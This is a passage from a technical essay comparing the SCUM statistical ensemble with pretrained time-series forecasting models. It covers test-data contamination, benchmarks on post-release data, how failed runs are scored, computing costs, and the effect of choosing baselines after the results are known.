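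When the data were not preprocessed beforehand, every model with built-in preprocessing was more accurate than every model without it. The models with it include ARIMA, ETS, Theta, PatchTST and a version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data, while those without it include linear regression and XGBoost, a tree-based method. The minimal preprocessing in most benchmarks therefore favours classical and pretrained models over simple machine-learning models. It probably has little effect on a comparison between SCUM and Chronos-2.

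Padilha and colleagues report that choosing the best pipeline for each series reduced errors by 27 to 87 percent, depending on the model. Forecasters can achieve gains like these in practice only if they can choose the pipeline from past data. The smallest of 16 errors, picked with hindsight, would be low even if all the pipelines were equally good. More preprocessing also isn't always better. Applying both kinds of differencing to non-seasonal series amplified the noise, and errors became extremely large for several models when the software reversed the variance transformation.

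Poor set-up is therefore a serious objection to close results, such as the 1.8 percent lead of the first Chronos model. It is a weaker explanation for leads of 20 percent or more on tests that include SCUM, although fev-bench limited the history and season length SCUM could use.

### What pretrained models have already seen

SCUM fits its models to a single series, using only data from before the test period. A pretrained model may have trained on the test period or on data closely tied to it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data contain the test series, from indirect leakage, where they contain related series, such as readings from a nearby rain gauge that recorded the same storms.

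Hyndman cites a 2025 count by Meyer and colleagues, who found that of 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models, only 6 percent had never appeared in any of the models' training data. Very few of these datasets therefore offer a clean test of all 22 models at once. A typical model may still have seen less than 94 percent of its test data, because a dataset is excluded from the 6 percent even if only one of the 22 models trained on it.

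Estimates of how much leakage helps vary widely. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which adding correlated series from the same period to a small transformer's training data changed its error by about 12 percent on average. GIFT-Eval compares the pretrained model Moirai with a version retrained without the benchmark's training data. The original did better on most of the affected datasets, especially at longer horizons.

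The Chronos paper allows another rough estimate of how much a model gains from having trained on a dataset's history. Chronos-T5 Large had trained on the earlier parts of 15 test datasets, and on these its relative MASE was 6 percent lower than PatchTST's (0.695 against 0.740). On the 27 zero-shot datasets, it was 1.6 percent higher. PatchTST trained on each dataset's history in both groups, so familiarity with the data may have lowered Chronos's error by about 8 percent relative to PatchTST's. The two groups also contain different kinds of data, which could account for some of the difference. Chronos never saw the test periods, so the estimate covers only the benefit of knowing a series' past, which is a smaller advantage than having seen the test values.

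### A direct measurement on rain gauges

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of direct leakage in the released Chronos models. The Chronos training data include daily records from one group of American rain gauges but not from other gauges in the same national network. They took 300 stretches of 576 days from each group, all from 2010 to 2014, and matched 299 of the 300 from the included gauges to the training files value by value. The models received 512 days of each stretch and forecast the remaining 64.

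The models did slightly worse on the gauges from their training data than on other gauges. The gauges from their training data were harder to forecast, however, which could hide a small benefit from having seen the records. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put an upper limit of 5.2 percent on that benefit, or 5.7 percent when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same weather. Five checkpoints of other models, whose published training data don't list these gauges, gave a similar limit of 5.8 percent.

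These are percentages of Chronos's training loss because MASE was useless here. About 73 percent of days were dry, so the median forecast was nearly always zero, and a model that always forecast zero would have had the same MASE.

A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues planted copies of series in the training data and continued training. The models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a copied series before they forecast it measurably better, except for Moirai, which showed no effect even after 320. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of these gauge records appeared in only about one of Chronos's unmixed training examples.

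The limit applies to one family of models and one kind of data. It also excludes any benefit from what the models had learned about American weather in general, which helped on both groups of gauges. Still, these studies suggest an advantage of 5 to 12 percent, which could easily have produced the first Chronos's narrow lead over SCUM, but not all of Chronos-2's 23 percent lead on fev-bench.

### Tests on data newer than the models

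The surest way to prevent direct leakage is to test the models on data recorded after their release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this with seven groups of series, starting the forecasts on 1 January 2026. They ran four classical models but no statistical ensemble. The table compares the MASE of the best classical model in each group with that of the best pretrained one.

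| Data | Best classical | Best pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.695 (TimesFM-2.5) | −25% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.089 (TimesFM-2.5) | −27% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | −17% |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | −12% |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | −13% |
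| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | +11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 (Seasonal Naive) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | −1% |

The table leaves out TimesFM-3. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that every model they tested came out before 2026, but *Foundation or Formula?* dates the release of TimesFM-3 to 31 August 2026. Its documented training data end in 2023, so they probably don't include the values it was tested on, but its release date doesn't guarantee that. Leaving it out makes little difference, since it was at most 1.5 percent more accurate than the models shown.

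Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, though not significantly ahead of the best pretrained models, and no method stood out on exchange rates. SCUM would probably have narrowed the pretrained models' lead in the five groups they won, but not overturned it, because its error on the 27 zero-shot datasets was only 4 percent lower than that of the best single classical model.

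The largest wins came on Wikipedia page views, which made up most of the training data for TimesFM. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that a model can't have memorised the answers from a later test period but is still familiar with the type of data. To separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of the series, they compared pretrained models on the same series. The TimesFM models ranked ahead of the Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia data and by only 0.09 elsewhere. The first Chronos was also trained on page views for 100,000 Wikipedia articles, so this comparison may be between models with more and less exposure to Wikipedia data.

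Whether such familiarity is unfair depends on the user. It is an advantage for someone who forecasts web traffic, but a model's 27 percent gain on Wikipedia is no reason to expect the same gain when forecasting sales of machine parts.

The result was less favourable on economic data. *Foundation or Formula?* tested classical and pretrained models on 101 monthly series from 2025 and 2026 and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Two of the models, TiRex and Chronos-2, came out during the test period. In the months from November 2025 onward alone, ARIMA still had the lowest MASE, at 0.722, while TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive methods.

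*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new data, ranks eight pretrained models alongside ARIMA, ETS, a moving average and Seasonal Naive. Pretrained models took the top six places on all three of its measures, at both 7 and 24 steps ahead. But ARIMA and ETS beat two of the pretrained models, Sundial and the first Toto, on squared error at 24 steps. This benchmark has no statistical ensemble either.

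New data can be easier or harder to forecast than old data for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from 2024 onwards was easier to forecast, by about twice the difference between their two groups of gauges. A fall in one model's accuracy on newer data is therefore poor evidence of earlier leakage. Comparing two models on the same new series avoids this problem because the difficulty is the same for both.

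The protection is also temporary. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) points out that once researchers release a benchmark, its data can enter the next round of training. It proposes altering series at test time with controlled disturbances that were not in any model's training data. Live platforms such as TS-Arena also avoid the problem.

### Information that only one side receives

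Some differences in information favour the classical models. In its simulations, *Foundation or Formula?* gave every classical method the true season length and gave TimesFM-3 only the numbers. This is realistic, since most users know that their data are monthly, but it can change the result. On one seasonal process with only two years of monthly data, Seasonal Naive had a MASE of 1.09 with the season length and 4.26 without it.

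The study also tested TimesFM-3 on seasonal data with the month of the year as an extra input. The model's error rose in seven of eight cases, so leaving out calendar information, at least in this form, had not put it at a disadvantage.

Tasks with covariates such as prices and promotions favour the pretrained models that can use them. SCUM does not use covariates, and a forecaster who knew next week's promotions would not choose a method that left them out. A fairer classical baseline for these tasks would be a model that accepts covariates, such as ARIMA with added regression terms.

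### Failed runs and extreme scores

Some comparisons have no SCUM forecast to score. Ansari and colleagues give a model a relative score of 1 when it fails to produce a forecast, which can help or hurt the model depending on how well it would have done.

SCUM has no result on M4's monthly data, one of the 15 datasets that Chronos had trained on, and scoring the missing result as 1 probably hurt it. ETS and Theta both finished there, with relative MASEs of 0.77. In the M4 competition, SCUM was more accurate than either ETS or DOTM on these same 48,000 series, so a score of about 0.74 would be a fair guess. Using that guess would lower SCUM's overall relative MASE on the 15 datasets from 0.94 to 0.92. SCUM also has no result on three other datasets in this group: 15-minute electricity use, London smart meters and half-hourly taxi trips. Theta was about level with Seasonal Naive on two of these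 and 17 percent worse on electricity, so a score of 1 is a reasonable stand-in for SCUM on all three.

The rule probably helped SCUM on Traffic, a zero-shot dataset of hourly road use in the San Francisco area. ETS had a relative MASE of 1.56 on this dataset and Theta 1.67, both much worse than Seasonal Naive. SCUM might have done better than these two members. On hourly pedestrian counts, ETS and Theta also did worse than Seasonal Naive, but SCUM's error was only 4 percent larger than Seasonal Naive's. On the Texas electricity data, SCUM's error was 72 percent larger than Seasonal Naive's.

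Chronos and SCUM were so close overall that handling this one dataset differently noticeably changes Chronos-T5 Large's lead on the 27 zero-shot datasets.

| SCUM's score on Traffic | SCUM's relative MASE | Chronos's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Traffic out for both models | 0.832 | under 1% |
| 1, as published | 0.838 | 1.8% |
| 1.56, the same as ETS | 0.852 | 3.4% |

An extreme score can worsen a model's overall score more than a missing one. SCUM completed 11 of the 15 datasets that Chronos had trained on, and on ten of them its relative WQL ranged from 0.62 to 1.11. Multiplying these ten scores by the four 1s for missing runs gives 0.174, and the 14th root is 0.88. The eleventh dataset is KDD Cup 2018, where SCUM's WQL of 7.631 was 13.7 times Seasonal Naive's. Including it raises the product to 2.38, and the 15th root, SCUM's overall relative WQL, is 1.06.

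If SCUM had crashed on KDD Cup 2018, it would have received a 1 there and an overall score of 0.89. Under this rule, a model therefore scores better by producing no forecast than by producing a terrible one. A user might also prefer no forecast to a wildly wrong one, but they can't tell from the overall score which happened. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by listing the failures and also reporting scores on only the datasets both models completed.

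SCUM's WQL of 7.631 probably comes from CES or DOTM, which Ansari and colleagues did not score separately. ARIMA had a WQL of 0.528 and ETS had 2.266, both much better than SCUM's.

The same problem can affect neural models. In an early run by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, one almost constant series of Danish hydropower data raised the average MASE of two neural models on the electricity group to around a million. They then excluded any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history, which removed only that one. Their conclusion from average ranks was the same with or without that series.

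## What accuracy costs in computing time

SCUM is quick on a few hundred monthly series but slow on millions of series or on long hourly ones, because the software fits all four models again for every forecast. A pretrained model takes much more computing time to build but can take much less to run. Which takes less time overall depends on which steps researchers count, and on their data and hardware.

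### Fitting, training and inference

A local model has no training stage that a user could finish in advance. When new data arrive, the software estimates the parameters again. If a company forecasts $N$ series on $R$ occasions, and each member takes a time $c$ per series, then

$$\text{SCUM's time}=NR\,\left(c_{\text{ETS}}+c_{\text{CES}}+c_{\text{ARIMA}}+c_{\text{DOTM}}\right)$$

The developer of a pretrained model spends computing time $F$ once, on training. After that, each forecast needs only inference, which means running the trained network on a series' history. If inference takes time $c_{\text{inf}}$ per series, the total is $F+NR\,c_{\text{inf}}$, and someone who downloads the model spends only $NR\,c_{\text{inf}}$.

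Ansari and colleagues report training the first Chronos models on a machine with eight A100 GPUs (processors that do many calculations at once). The machine rented for $32.77 an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Training hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 Mini | 20 million | 7.7 | $252 |
| Chronos-T5 Small | 46 million | 7.7 | $253 |
| Chronos-T5 Base | 200 million | 18.0 | $588 |
| Chronos-T5 Large | 710 million | 63.1 | $2,066 |

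These figures cover one training run per model and leave out the experiments behind the design.

A task-specific model must be trained separately on each dataset. Ansari and colleagues let five such networks, including PatchTST, train for up to four hours each per dataset, so training one network on all 42 datasets could take up to 168 hours. Training Chronos-T5 Large took 63 hours, but on far more powerful hardware.

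Pretrained models can still be slow at inference. LLMTime, which relies on a large language model, took about 0.8 seconds per predicted value on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, a 24-hour forecast with 20 sampled futures takes more than six minutes per series (24 × 20 × 0.8 seconds), or about 92 hours for the 862 series of the Traffic dataset. The larger Chronos models were about as fast as some classical models but slower than the task-specific networks. Ansari and colleagues did not try models above 710 million parameters because inference would have been too slow for practical use.

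### Why SCUM slows down

Petropoulos and Svetunkov timed their method, SCUM, on a laptop without parallel processing, using 100 simulated monthly series of each length. The table gives the average seconds per series. The last column is SCUM's time minus the ETS and ARIMA times, which is roughly the time CES and DOTM take.

| History | ETS | ARIMA | SCUM | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.88 | 0.76 |
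| 120 months | 0.63 | 2.82 | 4.49 | 1.04 |
| 180 months | 0.73 | 1.28 | 3.31 | 1.30 |
| 240 months | 0.81 | 1.91 | 4.29 | 1.56 |

SCUM took between 3.5 and 7 times as long as ETS alone, which Petropoulos and Svetunkov consider a moderate increase. Computing times for ETS and the remaining models rise steadily with the length of the series, because the software goes through the whole history each time it tries new parameters. ARIMA's times are less regular, since the number of models it tries depends on the series. Its R function also switches by default to a faster approximation for series longer than 150 observations, which probably explains why 180 months took less time than 120.

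A long seasonal cycle makes each pass take longer. A monthly ETS model has 12 seasonal starting values, while an hourly model with a weekly cycle has 168. ARIMA slows down more because its usual fitting algorithm summarises the past in a list of numbers and, at each observation, updates a square table with one row and one column per number. The list has about 30 numbers for the largest monthly model that SCUM allows and about 340 for the largest hourly one, so the table grows from about 900 entries to more than 115,000.

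Which member is slowest also depends on the software. CodSpeed, a service that tracks the speed of programs, lists tests of StatsForecast in which automatic ETS took about 410 milliseconds, ARIMA 18 and CES 3 (14 in September 2025). On the laptop, ETS was always faster than ARIMA. CodSpeed's tests use their own data, so the times don't carry over to a typical series.

### From one series to a million

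Petropoulos and Svetunkov work on retail forecasting, where large companies need close to a million forecasts a day. At the laptop's speed, SCUM would take 22 to 52 days to forecast a million monthly series, and ETS alone would take six to nine. A company using SCUM would need at least 22 such processors running around the clock to keep up with daily forecasts.

The work is easy to split across processors because each series is fitted separately. If it were split evenly with no overhead, 96 processors would finish the million series in 5.5 to 13 hours. Nixtla fitted ETS to the 30,490 series of M5 in five and a half minutes on 11 eight-core machines; one of those machines would take about an hour.

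Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 makes over 300 forecasts a second on a single A10G, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a million forecasts take less than an hour. The ratio of this speed to SCUM's, roughly 600 to 1,300, means little because SCUM's speed was measured on one laptop processor running R code from 2018. Ansari and colleagues also state their figure without a series length or horizon. The model accepts up to 8,192 past values and forecasts up to 1,024 steps, and long inputs take more computation than short ones.

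Nixtla's runs on M5 data give a somewhat better comparison. An ensemble of ETS and DOTM forecast about 36 series a second on a large cloud machine, and the series averaged more than 1,500 days of history. At that speed, a million series would take nearly eight hours, and SCUM would take longer because it also includes CES and ARIMA. Chronos-2 on one GPU is therefore probably several times faster than SCUM on a large CPU machine, but measuring the difference would require a test on the same series.

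### Opposite verdicts on Chronos

In the 2024 exchange over Chronos, Nixtla and Shchur disagreed about speed as well as accuracy. Nixtla reported that SCUM was five times faster than Chronos, while Shchur found Chronos significantly faster on average. Both results can be correct because the set-ups differed in almost every respect that affects speed.

| | Nixtla | Shchur |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12, nearly all yearly, quarterly or monthly | 28, including hourly and half-hourly data |
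| Series | Over 50,000 | Over 200,000 |
| History given to SCUM | All of it | Last 5,000 observations |
| Series per batch on the GPU | 8 | 16 for Chronos Large, 64 for Mini |
| Compiled code | Reused between datasets | Compiled again for each, adding about 45 seconds |

The choice of datasets probably had the largest effect on computing time. SCUM takes longer to run as the history grows, whereas the first Chronos uses at most the last 512 values. Nixtla's 12 datasets contain about 3.7 million observations in all. The larger test includes Traffic, an hourly dataset that alone has 15 million observations and a long seasonal cycle. On some datasets SCUM ran for more than 24 hours, so Shchur ran the datasets in parallel and capped the histories at 5,000 observations.

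Average running time may not show how the models compare on individual datasets. Suppose SCUM takes one minute on a small dataset and 24 hours on a large one, while Chronos takes five minutes on the small one and one hour on the large one. Chronos's average time is then about 22 times shorter, even though SCUM is five times faster on the small dataset.

Nixtla's choice of hardware also favoured SCUM. Nixtla ran SCUM on a machine with 96 virtual processors and Chronos on one with an A10G GPU and 16 virtual processors. If SCUM's speed is proportional to the number of processors, it would have run six times more slowly on the second machine, making it slightly slower than Chronos instead of five times faster. The comparison would change again on an ordinary laptop without a GPU, because Chronos would also slow down.

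The batch size is the number of series that the GPU processes at once. Shchur pointed out that the GPU could safely handle 16 series with the largest Chronos model, twice as many as Nixtla used. Doubling the batch size can at best halve the running time, so that change alone would not have closed a fivefold gap.

Nixtla's code was also inefficient because it padded every series in a dataset with empty values to match the longest one. In M4's yearly data, the average history is 31 years, but the longest is 835, so Chronos processed 512 values for every yearly series, most of them padding. The padding doesn't change what the model can learn from the series, but the GPU still spends time on it.

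Compilation added to SCUM's running time in Shchur's test. StatsForecast translates its Python code into fast machine code the first time it runs. Nixtla compiled once for many datasets, whereas Shchur's test repeated the step for all 28, which added about 21 minutes in total. Compilation time could decide the result on a dataset of 200 short series, but it is trivial next to a 24-hour run, and Shchur notes that it did not change the ranking.

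Newer models have made this dispute less important. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, down from 710 million, and predicts quantiles directly instead of generating 20 sample forecasts one step at a time.

### Two weeks of computing on M3

A deep-learning ensemble can be more accurate than a statistical one and still be a poor choice for routine use. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 observations of history. The deep-learning ensemble was the median of 200 networks, 50 of each of four types. The statistical ensemble was the median of ETS and ARIMA, which for two forecasts equals the mean. The computing times cover both training and forecasting for all 1,045 series.

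| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 12.71 | 1.05 | 1 |
| ETS | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 |
| ARIMA | 11.98 | 0.91 | 44 |
| ETS and ARIMA combined | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 |
| Feed-Forward, 50 networks | 11.51 | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| Transformer, 50 networks | 11.36 | 0.96 | 1,374 |
| WaveNet, 50 networks | 11.51 | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| DeepAR, 50 networks | 11.25 | 0.93 | 9,064 |
| All 200 networks combined | 10.41 | 0.86 | 20,680 |

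The 200 networks reduced sMAPE by 5.1 percent and MASE by 2.3 percent compared with the statistical pair, but took 265 times as long, or just over two weeks. They also used about 8,100 times as many arithmetic operations, a measure that doesn't depend on the speed of the machine.

Finding good settings for the four types of network added 7,289 hours, or about ten months of machine time, to those two weeks. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (2023) calls methods with such requirements "highly impractical for the typical user". A company would not repeat this tuning for every forecast, however, so the computing time per forecast depends on how long the settings remain useful.

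The extra computing helped only at longer horizons. The networks' sMAPE was 8.1 percent higher than the statistical pair's for the first month ahead, but 8.5 percent lower for months 13 to 18. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to training, because ETS and ARIMA minimise the error one step ahead, while the networks learn to forecast all 18 months together.

About 75 networks were nearly as accurate as 200, and using only 75 would cut the computing time to a little over five days. That is still about 100 times as long as the statistical pair takes.

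SCUM, which adds DOTM and CES to ETS and ARIMA, might have been a stronger baseline than that pair. On all 3,003 M3 series, DOTM alone had an sMAPE of 12.90, compared with 13.04 for the pair and 12.27 for the 200 networks. At Petropoulos and Svetunkov's speed for series of 120 months, all four models would forecast the 1,045 series in about 78 minutes, the same time as the pair took here.

### A commercial service on M5

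Nixtla's *Amazon’s AutoML vs open source statistical methods* compares a small statistical ensemble with Amazon Forecast, a paid service that automatically chooses and combines models for each series. The ensemble is the median of ETS and DOTM, two of SCUM's four members. Nixtla added up both sides' forecasts for each product in each store to get store, state and national totals. The cost figures come from a Reddit post by fedegarzar presenting the comparison.

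| | ETS and DOTM | Amazon Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error (WRMSSE, the official M5 measure) | 0.670 | 1.618 |
| Time | 14.3 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| Cost | $1.20 | $803.53 |

Almost all of the difference in accuracy shown in the table comes from higher levels of aggregation, especially total sales, where the errors were 0.424 and 1.912. For individual products in individual stores, both methods had an error of 0.914.

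The way Nixtla used Amazon's forecasts probably explains much of this. Nixtla requested three quantiles and scored the middle one, the median. Suppose 1,000 products each sell five units on one day in ten, at random. The median forecast for every product is zero, so the forecasts add up to zero, while total sales average 500 units a day. ETS and DOTM estimate something closer to average sales, which can sensibly be added up. Forecasts of the average also do best on M5's squared-error measure. Nixtla's result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate Amazon's models would have been with mean forecasts.

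Amazon Forecast took about 17 times as long as the ensemble but cost 669 times as much, because customers pay for a managed service as well as machine time. The ensemble's $1.20 covers only the rent for a cloud server, not the wages of someone who can set it up.

ETS alone had an error of 0.672 here, and adding DOTM reduced it by only 0.4 percent.

The server had 96 virtual processors and rented for about $5 an hour, which gives a rough idea of what SCUM costs. If those processors were as fast as Petropoulos and Svetunkov's laptop, a million monthly forecasts would cost between $27 and $65. Training Chronos-T5 Large cost as much as 32 to 76 million such forecasts, a total that a retailer making a million a day would reach in one to two and a half months. Forecasting 500 series with SCUM would cost a small business a few cents, so computing cost should hardly affect its choice.

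### How running times shape benchmarks

People who build benchmarks have to run every baseline on every dataset, and they often shorten the histories to save time. The next table shows the history limits in several tests as weeks of hourly data.

| Test | Limit in observations | Weeks of hourly data |
|---|---|---|
| M4 entry | 5,000, for DOTM only | 30 |
| Shchur's 2024 extension | 5,000 | 30 |
| Chronos paper, ETS and Theta alone | 2,500 | 15 |
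| Chronos paper, ARIMA alone | 1,000 | 6 |
| fev-bench | 1,000 | 6 |

All of these limits allow less than a full year of hourly data. The loss may be small for SCUM, which models only one seasonal cycle and so couldn't use a yearly pattern in hourly data. Six weeks contain six examples of each hour of the week. But Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 observations, or about 49 weeks, so on fev-bench it can use roughly eight times as much history as SCUM.

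Time limits can also leave an ensemble without a result, because it finishes only when its slowest member does. In the Chronos paper, SCUM has no result on five datasets, and neither does ARIMA. Theta finished on all five and ETS on two. ARIMA was therefore probably the bottleneck, although SCUM has scores on three other datasets where ARIMA has none. One of the five is M4's monthly data, whose 48,000 series, at about 4.3 seconds each, would take 57 hours on one processor but less than four on 16.

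Researchers who don't have the computing time for a full run could score every method on the same random sample of series. SCUM would need little more than an hour on one laptop processor to forecast 1,000 of the M4 monthly series. Sampling adds some uncertainty to the score, but that is better than leaving SCUM unscored and treating it as equal to Seasonal Naive. Sampling helps less with data such as Traffic, which is difficult because the series are long.

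Ansari and colleagues left the neural model LLMTime out of their tests on some large datasets because running it would have taken too much computation. Computing time is probably also one reason why some benchmarks run ARIMA and ETS separately but include no ensemble. However, averaging the two forecasts takes almost no extra time once both models have run, so there is little reason to leave the average out of a benchmark that already includes both.

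### Plotting accuracy against cost

A plot of error against computing time or money shows both accuracy and computing requirements. A ranking by accuracy alone leaves out the two weeks that the M3 networks needed, and a ranking by speed alone would put Naive2 first. Makridakis and colleagues plotted error against computing time for M3, using a logarithmic scale for time. On an ordinary scale that reaches 20,680 minutes, ETS and the statistical pair would fall on almost the same spot.

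A method can be ruled out if another is both faster and more accurate. ARIMA took longer than ETS on the M3 series and had a higher sMAPE, so there was no reason to use it alone. Each of the four groups of 50 networks was slower and less accurate than the statistical pair. That leaves four methods from the table: Naive2, ETS, the statistical pair and the 200 networks. Each is more accurate than any faster method, so the choice among them depends on how much extra computing time a gain in accuracy justifies.

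Petropoulos and Svetunkov suggest converting the extra computing time into money and comparing it with the cost of the errors it avoids. Suppose method B costs more than method A but has a lower error, with costs $C_A$ and $C_B$ and errors $e_A$ and $e_B$. If reducing the error by one point is worth $v$ to the user, B is the better choice when

$$v>\frac{C_B-C_A}{e_A-e_B}$$

Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour. Replacing ETS with the statistical pair costs $0.73 and lowers sMAPE by 0.20, or about $3.70 per point. Replacing the pair with the 200 networks costs $343 and lowers sMAPE by 0.56, or about $610 per point. A company that loses $100 for each point of error is better off with the pair, while one that loses $1,000 is better off with the networks. If the second company also had to pay for tuning and could spread that cost over only ten rounds of forecasts, the networks would cost about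 $1,900 per point, and the pair would be the better choice.

Retraining frequency also affects a method's computing time. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) studies the trade-off between accuracy and computing time for ten models and eight ensembles at different retraining frequencies. Retraining a network once a month takes much less computing time than retraining it every day, and the plot should show the two schedules as separate points if their errors differ.

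A plot comparing SCUM with a pretrained model is fair only if both forecast the same series over the same horizon. Money is a better scale than minutes when one method runs on CPUs and the other on a GPU. The cost includes pretraining for a developer who has to pay for it, but not for a user who downloads the finished model. Running forecasts at night on a GPU that a company owns and would otherwise leave idle costs it almost nothing extra, while a company without a GPU has to include the rent.

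A deadline can rule out the more accurate method. Suppose a retailer has five hours each night to forecast a million monthly series on 96 processors. At the laptop's speed, SCUM needs at least 5.5 hours and misses the deadline, while ETS needs no more than 2.4. The retailer then has to use the less accurate ETS, rent more processors for SCUM, or test whether a pretrained model on a GPU is fast and accurate enough.

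## Choosing the baseline after results are known

A comparison can mislead because of who chose the baseline and when, even if there is no leakage and both the model and the baseline are well set up. Post-hoc selection means choosing a baseline, dataset or metric after seeing results that bear on the choice. SCUM is an obvious case to examine because its reputation comes from M4 and researchers still test new models on M4 data.

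### The argument against SCUM

Anyone entering M4 with a simple ensemble had many to choose from. Four models can be chosen from the runner-up's nine in 126 ways, and their forecasts can be combined by mean or median. That makes 252 possible ensembles, not counting those with other models or unequal weights.

SCUM became known because it did well in the M4 competition. If it had finished thirtieth, developers of neural models would probably never have run it. They have tested it on series from M4 or similar ones. The 27 zero-shot datasets used by Ansari and colleagues include M4's yearly and quarterly series, and *Foundation or Formula?* used M4's monthly series.

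A method that ranks near the top of a large competition usually owes its score to some luck as well as skill, and the luck does not carry over to other series. A new model tested on the M4 series has to beat a SCUM score that probably includes such luck, so that score would exaggerate how hard SCUM is to beat in general.

The facts in this argument are correct. What matters is whether the luck is large enough to change a comparison.

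### How much luck a high rank contains

Suppose ten methods are equally accurate, and chance adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. The best of the ten scores will, on average, be about $1.54\sigma$ better than the score the methods would all get without noise.

The exaggeration is smaller if the methods share some of the noise, which they do when they forecast the same series. An unexpected recession hurts them all. If the noise in any two scores has correlation $r$, the best of $n$ methods looks too good by an average of

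$$c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal values.

| Equally good methods | Best score, $r=0$ | Best score, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56\sigma$ | $0.18\sigma$ |
| 5 | $1.16\sigma$ | $0.37\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.54\sigma$ | $0.49\sigma$ |
| 50 | $2.25\sigma$ | $0.71\sigma$ |

SCUM came sixth of about 50 entries in M4. If 50 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sixth best would look about $1.2\sigma$ better than it really was, and the winner would look roughly twice that much better.

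A rough value for $\sigma$ comes from *Foundation or Formula?*, where the OWAs of M4 entries on 1,000 monthly series differed by up to 0.03 from their published scores on all monthly series. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of series, so on M4's 100,000 series it would be about ten times smaller, or 0.003. Luck would then have lowered SCUM's OWA by less than 0.004, or under half a percent, whereas SCUM beat Comb by 5.6 percent.

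The true noise is probably larger, because many M4 series cover the same economies in the same years and so are not independent. If it were three times as large, SCUM's advantage from luck would be a little over 1 percent.

These figures also assume that all the entries were equally good, which they were not. If true accuracy varies between entries with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected share of luck in an entry's lead over the average entry is

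$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 1 percent for noise and 3 percent for true differences between entries, about a tenth of an entry's lead over the average is expected to be luck. For an entry that scored 5 percent better than average, that is half a percentage point.

Luck on this scale is negligible compared with Chronos-2's 23 percent lead on fev-bench, but it could matter on M4's monthly series, where the four newest pretrained models finished within 1 percent of SCUM.

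Leaving M4 out of a test is another way to estimate how much SCUM benefits from being chosen after the M4 results were known. On the 25 zero-shot datasets in the Chronos paper that don't come from M4, SCUM's relative MASE is 0.847, compared with 0.838 on the full zero-shot set, and Chronos-T5 Large's lead grows from 1.8 to 2.9 percent. Some of that change must reflect SCUM's skill rather than how it was chosen, since its models suit yearly and quarterly data like the M4 datasets left out.

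### SCUM's record outside M4

Petropoulos and Svetunkov fixed SCUM's four members before anyone could score them on M4's withheld values, so they cannot have used those values to choose the members. They don't describe how they chose these four, but one member, DOTM, extends the Theta method, which had won M3, so past success did influence the choice. Fixing the members early also answers only part of the argument, because other researchers adopted SCUM after seeing its rank.

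SCUM's sixth place in M4 is a better defence, because someone looking for the statistical ensemble with the most flattering score would have picked a higher-placed entry. *M4 Forecast Competition Summary* lists a weighted ensemble of statistical models in third place. Every entry from second to seventh combined forecasts in some way. Six different combinations are unlikely to have all done well by luck, so SCUM's result probably owes more to combining forecasts than to a fortunate choice of four models.

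The best check is how SCUM performs on series that did not contribute to its reputation. In the tests by Ansari and colleagues, SCUM's MASE was 3.8 percent lower than that of Theta, the closest single classical method, both on M4's yearly and quarterly series and on the nine datasets from M1, M3 and the Tourism competition. If luck on M4 had produced much of SCUM's advantage, that advantage should have been smaller on the other competitions.

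SCUM's lead over Theta was smaller on 13 datasets from outside these competitions. It beat Theta on nine of them, but its average error was only 1.2 percent lower. Most of the drop in its lead came from the Australian electricity demand dataset, where SCUM's error was 59 percent higher than Theta's.

Those competition series are all older than SCUM, and forecasters knew M1 and M3 well when they designed their M4 entries. According to the dates in the paper's dataset descriptions, four of the 42 test datasets contain observations from after M4 ended in May 2018. The table gives the MASE scores for those four datasets.

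| Dataset | Recorded until | SCUM | ETS | Theta | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rideshare, New York, hourly | December 2018 | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.970 | 1.028 |
| Covid deaths, daily | August 2020 | 33.595 | 38.114 | 45.407 | 31.705 |
| Pedestrian counts, Melbourne, hourly | 2020 | 0.382 | 0.487 | 1.275 | 0.383 |
| Electricity load, Texas, hourly | 2021 | 1.308 | 2.826 | 1.306 | 1.284 |

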